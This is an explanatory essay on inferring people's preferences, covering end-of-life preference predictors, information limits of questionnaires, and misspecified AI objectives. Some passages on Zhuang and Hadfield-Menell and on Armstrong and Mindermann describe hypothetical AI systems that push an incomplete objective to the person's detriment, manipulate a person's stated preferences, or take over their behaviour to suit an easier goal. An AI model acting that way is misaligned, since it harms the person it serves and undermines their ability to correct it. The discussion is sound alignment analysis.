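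### Whether the wishes last

A record of what a patient wanted last year may be out of date, even if it was accurate when it was made. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or treatment preferences.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the review counted any patient who changed even once, so the share who changed tends to grow with the number of times researchers ask. Suppose people give their usual answer 86% of the time, as in the hard kidney cases, and never really change their minds. About 24% would appear to change if asked twice, and 53% if asked five times. Among the better studies in the review, the share was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment. An earlier review,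 which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises, found that most patients' preferences were stable and about 30% changed unpredictably. Murali and colleagues note that such reviews relied on studies that asked only twice, at short intervals.

Some of the changes follow a pattern. In single studies, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and patients who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over length. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment, which better information might correct. The effect of hopelessness is harder to classify, because hopelessness could distort what a patient wants or be an accurate response to their situation.

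Illness and disability can also change how people see a life they once dreaded. A healthy man who refuses in advance to live with paralysis is partly predicting how it would feel, and such predictions are often wrong. His refusal may be sincere and medically well informed, yet he might come to value that life if he had it.

Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed about as often as treatment preferences, although values histories rest partly on the hope that general values outlast opinions about particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that five values, including comfort and independence, kept the same importance for at least 80% of them, while extending life did so for only 61%. But 89% of participants rated comfort as important at the start, so knowing that a patient values comfort hardly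 distinguishes them from anyone else. Extending life, which only 43% rated as important, best distinguished one patient from another but was also the least stable value.

### Predicting from people like the patient

A statistical rule might predict patients' wishes about as accurately as their relatives, who often guess wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

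The rule used no information about the patient, not even age or sex, and still did as well as people who had known the patient for years. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would draw on large surveys that ask people about their background, health, values and experiences, and what they would want in hypothetical cases. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

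*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographics, one from the sort of data found in health records, and one from richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

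This accuracy should again be compared with that of always predicting the most common answer. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that 65.2% of older adults in a Swiss national survey wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model improved on that by only five or six percentage points.

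Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR given outside a hospital. Those who did know were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. They may have differed from the others in other ways too, but many people probably wanted CPR because they overestimated the chance of survival. A model trained on such answers would reproduce the mistake, so its developers would have to explain the survival rates to respondents first and train it on their reconsidered answers.

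### A model of the patient

Earp and colleagues propose a *personalised* predictor, P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient. This material could include emails, health records, answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, and choices made in experiments that force trade-offs. If the patient had left too little, relatives could answer questions about her. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

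Nobody had finished and formally tested a full prototype of this proposal by April 2026. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) bases its case that the proposal will work partly on the Swiss result and partly on the 85% figure from the interview-based simulations of Americans. That figure is not the share of answers the models got right.

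Some studies have tested smaller parts of the idea more directly. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right 53% of the time after five examples and 64% after ten, and further examples added little. Its accuracy averaged 70.5% in the main experiment. A related abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes 50 synthetic patients, based on real choices about cancer care, who each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

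With two options, 70.5% is clearly better than chance. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that such results come from data in which patients had similar preferences. GPT-4 could have done well by learning what patients generally prefer, and it is unclear whether it would detect that one patient cares far more than others about cost.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It gives no baseline, and if participants saw the system's suggestion before answering, some may have gone along with it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one of their stated preferences during the process. Their lifestyle preferences stayed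 the same, but their goals of care and their trade-offs over pain and cost changed. For these people, the scenarios partly served as a reflection procedure, and a model trained only on their initial preferences would not have captured the ones they ended up with.

### Whether a prediction has any authority

When Fred consents to an operation, he authorises the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. Correctly predicting that he *would* consent is not the same act. Some ethicists therefore think that a deliberate statement in a directive respects a patient more than a very accurate prediction does.

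Earp and colleagues mostly accept that the prediction shouldn't decide. They want relatives and doctors to treat it as information, as they would a friend's memory of something Fred once said. It would be better to have the model draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. Other commentators suggested this, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. Fred's approval would then give the document authority. As with any summary of his values, he should answer the important items himself before he sees the draft.

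*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

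Privacy is a practical worry as well as a matter of principle, because the most revealing material is often private. Earp and colleagues reply that people can give permission in advance, rule out some sources, and have the model run on a local computer so that nothing leaves the hospital. This works for patients who plan ahead, but it is less help for S, who never gave permission and whose emails also contain other people's secrets.

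The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks which emails and posts should count and, if several reasonable versions of the model disagree, which one doctors should believe. One could pick the version that best predicts held-out answers from people who can still speak. That version would be the most accurate on average, but two versions with the same average accuracy could still make opposite predictions for S, and nobody could check them with her. Even a patient who recovered might report a different preference from before because the illness had changed them.

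*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model is unnecessary if the patient's own material makes their wishes clear, and has no basis for a prediction if it doesn't. This is persuasive when the evidence is very clear or almost absent, but a lot of evidence falls in between. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that finds an old email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. His family might never have found the email without the model. Once they have read it, they can judge how much it shows about his wishes, which is more useful to them than a percentage alone.

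### One value, two treatments

A decision aid can also suggest a goal of treatment directly from a patient's values. I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019) describes a randomised trial of such an aid in 13 intensive care units. Relatives of patients on life support reported the patient's values, and the aid used those values to suggest a goal. Nearly all the relatives chose a more aggressive goal than the aid suggested, and it didn't help them agree with clinicians. Hope or grief may have led the relatives away from what the patient would have wanted. But the aid may also have translated values into goals incorrectly, because the same value can fit opposite decisions.

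Suppose Fred has written, "Being able to look after myself matters more to me than living a long time." Years later, a stroke leaves him unable to swallow or communicate. With a feeding tube, he has a 30% chance of regaining his independence, a 50% chance of living for years with full-time care, and a 20% chance of dying soon anyway. Without it, he will die within weeks. (The probabilities are invented.)

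His daughter wants the tube, because it is his only chance of looking after himself again. His son wants to refuse it, because it will most likely leave him dependent on others. Both are applying his sentence correctly. Let death count as 0, an independent life as 1, and a dependent life as $-d$. The tube is then worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-d) + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.3 - 0.5d.$$

Fred's sentence is consistent with both $d = 0.2$ and $d = 1$. If $d = 0.2$, he would find dependence only slightly worse than death, so the tube is worth 0.2 and he should have it. If $d = 1$, the tube is worth −0.2 and he shouldn't.

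A time-limited trial of the kind Doukas and McCullough offered could settle the argument. Suppose doctors could tell after three months whether Fred was going to recover, and would stop the feeding if he wasn't. If those months were only a tenth as bad as years of dependence, the trial would be worth $0.3 - 0.05d$, and he should accept it under either figure. That depends on his willingness to have treatment withdrawn once it has started, and the Vermont quiz includes a direct question about this.

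Fred's sentence would have been enough if he had no chance of recovering his independence, or a 95% chance. But most people would choose the same way in those cases, so a rule based on the general public's choices would do about as well. For a chance in between, such as 30%, his family needs to know how bad he thinks dependence would be and how long he would put up with it for that chance of recovery. He would have to answer those questions himself, with the figures in front of him, and again if his health changed.

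## Working out how much precision a decision needs

Fred's questioners estimate that he would take a four-day week for 78.5% of his pay, but an estimate like this is typically off by about 3 percentage points. His employer is offering 80%. More questions would make the estimate more precise. Whether they are worth Fred's time depends on how much the questioners would learn from each answer and how bad a mistake would be for him.

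### How much an answer can tell

Engineers measure information in *bits*. An answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities provides one bit, and an answer that reduces a thousand of them to one provides about ten.

If true scores and errors both follow a normal distribution, a scale with reliability $r$ provides

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r)$$

bits about a person's true score. At a reliability of 0.80 that is 1.16 bits, only slightly more than the questioners would learn by finding out for certain whether Fred was above or below average. Raising the reliability to 0.95, which takes nearly five times as many items, adds exactly one bit.

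Nineteen such scales, one for each value in the finer version of Schwartz's circle, would provide at most about 22 bits, enough to distinguish about four million profiles. Real scales would provide less because some are less reliable and because neighbouring values overlap, so one score partly predicts the next. Some of those bits would also describe Fred's steady biases.

Suppose an AI needs Fred's complete ranking of 20 outcomes, from early retirement to living near his father. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. If all are equally likely to begin with, identifying Fred's takes $\log_2(20!)$, or about 61, bits of information. Even if everything the 19 scales measured were relevant to the ranking, more than 500 billion orders would remain possible.

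His questioners could ask him to choose between outcomes instead. A perfectly steady answer to a two-way question provides at most one bit, so they would need at least 62 questions. But people aren't perfectly steady, and in the kidney studies they departed from their usual choice in up to 14% of answers on the hard pairs. If someone departs from it with probability $p$, each answer provides at most

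$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 14% that is 0.42 bits, which raises the minimum to about 147 questions.

This minimum assumes that each departure is random and unrelated to the others, that every question divides the remaining orders into two equally likely halves, and that the questioners want to be almost certain of the whole ranking. A real questionnaire would need more, because comparing two named outcomes rarely divides the remaining orders so evenly, and because the last questions would be about outcomes that Fred likes almost equally, where his answers are least steady. His answers to easy questions are steadier, but the questioners could have guessed most of them.

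Some of the 14% may not be error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows mathematically that a fully rational person who has to choose between options they can't compare will appear to make random mistakes, more often on some pairs than on others. If Fred can't compare some of the 20 outcomes, he has no complete ranking to find, and 147 questions would produce a ranking more detailed than his preferences.

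### What other people's answers save

Most of the 2.4 quintillion possible orders are not anyone's actual ranking. If almost everyone agreed on which five outcomes are best, which five come next, and so on, and differed only in how they ordered each group of five, identifying Fred's ranking would take 28 bits, or at least 67 noisy answers. If people's rankings fell into just 1,000 common types, it would take 10 bits, or at least 24 answers.

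When people want similar things, researchers can pool their data to fit a more detailed model of their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps model of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, fitted to 110 million trips. The model had 360 million parameters, far more than one person's journeys could determine, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

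Asking fewer questions misrepresents unusual people. If Fred belongs to none of the 1,000 types, 24 answers will put him in the nearest one, and the result won't show that he doesn't fit. Models of individuals have so far missed most of the stable views that distinguish one person from another, so a questioner shouldn't count on so few questions being enough.

### What a mistake costs

Fred doesn't need a ranking of 20 outcomes to answer his employer. Suppose the lowest pay he would accept, if fully informed, is 78%, and that he accepts any offer above his questioners' estimate. If an offer is $g$ points above his true minimum and the estimate has a normally distributed error of typical size $\sigma$, his expected loss is

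$$g\times\Phi(-g/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(-g/\sigma)$ is the probability that the estimate leads him to refuse. The table uses an error of 3 points.

| Employer's offer | What Fred gains by accepting, in points of pay | Chance that he wrongly refuses | Expected loss, in points of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 82% | 4 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 12 | 0.003% | 0.0004 |

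For a 90% offer, a much cruder estimate would be enough, because even with an error of 6 points Fred would wrongly refuse only about 2% of the time. For a 79% offer, he would often choose wrongly but lose only one point. The expected loss is greatest between these two, and it never exceeds about $0.17\sigma$, which here is half a percentage point, or about £200 a year on a salary of £40,000. Halving the error would take about four times as many answers and would reduce his expected loss on the 80% offer by about £130 a year. Fred might reasonably decide that he has answered enough questions.

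The loss is small because the options really are close for Fred and the estimate is fairly good. A model can also rate two options as equal because its estimate is imprecise. When Fred's family was deciding about the feeding tube, his recorded values were consistent with any $d$ (how much worse than death he would find dependence) from 0.2 to 1. A model that used the midpoint, 0.6, would value the tube at $0.3-0.5\times0.6=0$, the same as refusing it. On a scale where an independent life is worth 1, Fred loses 0.2 by refusing the tube if $d$ is really 0.2, and loses 0.2 by accepting it if $d$ is really 1. If those two values are equally likely, his expected loss is 0.1 whichever option his family chooses. It would have been well worth spending half an hour asking him questions while he could still answer them.

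### Options that look better than they are

So far, someone other than the questioners has supplied the options. Fred's employer didn't know where the questioners' estimate was wrong, so the offer was not especially likely to be one they overrated. But an AI that searches for options and picks the one its model rates highest will tend to pick one that the model overrates.

Suppose an AI is looking for a new job for Fred. Ordinary jobs resemble the ones in his questionnaire. Their value to him averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's estimates have a typical error of 0.5. Strange jobs, such as looking after an uninhabited island, resemble nothing he was asked about. Their value averages −2, also with a standard deviation of 1, but the typical error is 3. These numbers are invented. The table shows the average result of choosing the job with the highest estimate.

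| Jobs of each kind searched | Best-looking ordinary job: estimate | Its real value | Best-looking strange job: estimate | Its real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 8.3 | −1.0 |

With one job of each kind, the strange one gets the higher estimate only about 28% of the time. When there are a thousand of each, the highest estimate nearly always goes to a strange one, and Fred ends up on the island in a job worth less to him than an average ordinary one. If the AI had searched only among ordinary jobs, searching more would have helped him, despite the errors.

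If the AI knows that strange jobs average −2 and that its estimates for them are typically off by 3, the standard correction reduces its estimate of 8.3 to −1.0, and it should choose the ordinary job. But to make this correction, the AI needs to know how wrong it is about jobs that none of Fred's answers cover, and it has no held-out answers about those jobs to check against. A stronger search therefore needs a better model, or at least a better account of where the model fails.

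### What the questionnaire leaves out

A questionnaire may also omit something that matters to Fred. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. Their example is a recommender system that increases advertising revenue and engagement but reduces variety and the community's well-being. The same reasoning applies to Fred's job.

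Suppose he cares equally about pay, free time, interesting work and friendships, and values the sum of his scores on the four. No score can be below zero, and his limited time and money keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. His questionnaire covered only pay and free time, so the AI tries to raise the sum of those two scores.

| Stage | Pay | Free time | Interesting work | Friendships | The AI's score | What Fred values |
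|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI helps Fred a lot, and anyone who checked on it partway would probably approve. After that its score keeps rising, but Fred's situation gets worse until he is worse off than when he started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. They assume that more of every attribute is always better, that raising one indefinitely means lowering another, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. They also assume that the machine's objective never changes and that the machine pursues it as far as it can. Then, however bad an outcome you name, the person eventually ends up at least that badly off, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes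 the objective omits and whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

These assumptions fit a very powerful AI with few constraints much better than one that negotiates Fred's hours. His employer will agree to only a few work schedules, and none of them would leave him without friends. The same incomplete questionnaire could therefore be adequate for negotiating his hours but disastrous if a very powerful AI used it to run his life.

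Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put a number on how much information a fixed objective would need. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a very capable machine brings about the outcome that its objective ranks highest among those it can reach. Whoever writes the objective doesn't know in advance which outcomes those will be. A share $s$ of outcomes is safe, the machine can reach any given outcome with probability $a$, and the result has to be safe with probability at least $v$. The objective must then contain at least

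$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

bits about what the person wants. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the result has to be safe half the time, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If the machine can reach only one outcome in a million, the total is 4 million bits, since the objective has to rank safe outcomes highly enough for whichever set turns out to be possible. At 0.42 bits each, that would take nearly ten million of Fred's answers.

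The huge total depends on the assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But Fred's dislike of pain, for example, rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes into clusters that are all safe or all unsafe wouldn't help much if a machine could reach either all of a cluster or none of it. If clusters are instead broad enough that the machine can nearly always reach something in each, $a$ is close to 1 for a cluster and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The real figure depends on how far people's preferences generalise, which the theorem doesn't determine.

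They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information can be enough to give the machine an objective that does better than acting with no information, as long as something keeps its optimisation weak enough. So the number of bits needed to make a model of Fred safe to use depends on how strongly the machine optimises.

### Keeping the question open

One reply is that an AI needn't treat Fred's questionnaire as final. It can stay uncertain about his preferences, ask him again when the answer matters, and avoid steps he couldn't undo. Marklund and colleagues also suggest this, since their theorem applies to an objective that somebody specifies once, before the AI has learned about the world.

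A decision needs less precision if it can be reversed. If Fred can try the four-day week for three months and then change back, wrongly accepting the offer costs him much less. Suppose his true minimum were 82%. Accepting 80% would cost him the equivalent of £800 over a full year, but only £200 over the trial, which would also give him information that no questionnaire could.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two further precautions. One is for the AI to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so that any rise in its score would be a real gain for the person. But in Fred's example, pay and free time can rise only at the expense of the other two attributes, so this rule would prevent any improvement. It is also hard to protect things that nobody has listed.

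The other precaution is to revise the objective regularly. At the start, extra resources do Fred most good if they go to pay and free time, so the questionnaire should ask about those two. When all four attributes reach 5, none deserves resources more than the others, and the AI should stop. If the questioners return before then, they can notice that his priorities have changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revisions guarantee improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes things slowly compared with how often the person reviews them, and leaves the person able to change its objective. If the AI can waste resources, in the worst case it sacrifices a great many friendships for a tiny rise in pay, and the only safe plan is to switch it off immediately.

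Asking again helps only if the possibilities the AI considers include something close to the truth. If they leave out friendships, for example, the AI won't ask about them. Fred also has to understand the question and answer it in time, and waiting has to be safe. A job offer may expire within a week, and a patient who can't swallow will die without a feeding tube while the family gathers more evidence.

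The AI must also not influence Fred's answers to suit itself. If it asks about his preferences every week, it has about fifty opportunities a year to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where an AI can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves some other, easier goal. Even if the AI thinks the new goal is very unlikely to count as what the person wants, the replacement can be worthwhile if satisfying that goal scores highly enough. And if the person is less than fully rational, the AI always gains by taking over, because it can at least pursue the person's own aims more efficiently.

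### When more answers can't help

All the calculations above treat the problem as imprecision, which more or better answers reduce. But sometimes two different accounts of a person's preferences predict exactly the same evidence, so no amount of evidence can favour one over the other. Statisticians say that such preferences are *not identified*.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he does. Both explanations fit the call, even though they attribute opposite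 preferences to her.

Watching Alice play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards would settle this only if we assume that she then acts on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if an AI makes no assumption of this kind, then whatever it does, there is some set of wants, compatible with everything the person has done, under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake could lose.

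Economists have found similar limits under much less extreme conditions. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that, for three models of imperfectly rational choice, several versions of the same model can fit equally well even when researchers see what someone picks from every possible set of options. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) considers cases in which people's preferences affect which options they face, as when someone who cares little about free time joins a firm that offers no part-time work. It proves that, in such cases, any pattern of choices could have come from some population of perfectly rational people. The choices still rule out some preferences, but they can't show whether people are rational.

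A questionnaire avoids that last difficulty because the questioner decides which options each person sees, and can also ask about beliefs separately from wants. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school admissions, explains that application lists alone can't show whether families want different schools or differ in how skilfully they choose what to list. Surveys have found that many applicants misjudge their chances of admission or misunderstand the rules, and researchers increasingly combine survey answers with the lists.

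A person's own account may not break the deeper tie. If Alice says she wanted the money, that settles it if she is honest and knows her own mind. But she might say the same, to Bob or to herself, if she had been trying to charm him. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove the general point for signed statements. Two worlds could have identical records even though the statement is true in one and false in the other because the signer was mistaken. Anyone who has only the records must reach the same verdict in both, and so must be wrong in one.

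Self-reports therefore break the tie only with an assumption about honesty and self-knowledge. The forum post *Normative assumptions* treats "stated regret is accurate" as one such assumption and suggests extending the same trust to other things people say. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's judgements of their own values and rationality change with details as trivial as question order, so "trust the person" doesn't pick out a single account. The questioner still has to say which answers to trust and under what conditions they should be given.

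This assumption is worth making because parts of it could be shown to be false. Fred's answers may change when he is anonymous, or he may turn out to have misunderstood the offer. By contrast, nothing he does could count against the idea that he pursues the opposite of what he wants with perfect consistency. But Fred will pass all of these tests if he has a false picture of himself that is stable, sincere and coherent.

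Researchers can also use people's statements without taking them at face value. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two job-seekers. One puts the chance of taking a job at 90% whatever it pays, and the other says 90% if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but the second clearly cares more about wages. The paper's method uses such answers to sort people into types and then studies what each type does.

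One study asked older Americans in 2016 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people were actually doing in 2018 were smaller, and estimates that combined the answers with this behaviour were close to those. The combined method can handle exaggerated answers, but it assumes that the hidden traits behind people's answers also drive their actions, and that the answers reveal enough about those traits. It also predicts what people will do, which may not be what they would want on reflection.

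Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle which of Fred's wants should count. Zhu (2026) makes this argument about brain scans in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. If two theories of how someone decides fit the same choices but predict different brain activity, a scan can distinguish them. But a scan can't show which choices serve the person's welfare, because that requires an argument about what makes someone better off. In Fred's case, that argument belonged on the page that fixed the target before anyone asked him a question.

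Another question can help only if the person would answer it differently depending on which explanation of his behaviour is right. Suppose Fred says he wants more free time but stays late at the office every evening. Perhaps he wants the time and can't tear himself away, or perhaps he likes the work and only thinks he ought to want the time. Before asking anything more, his questioners should write down what he would say in each case. If he would be happy to have somebody lock the office at five in one case but not the other, they should ask him about that. If they can't think of any question he would answer differently, they should stop asking, record both explanations, and say which one they are assuming.
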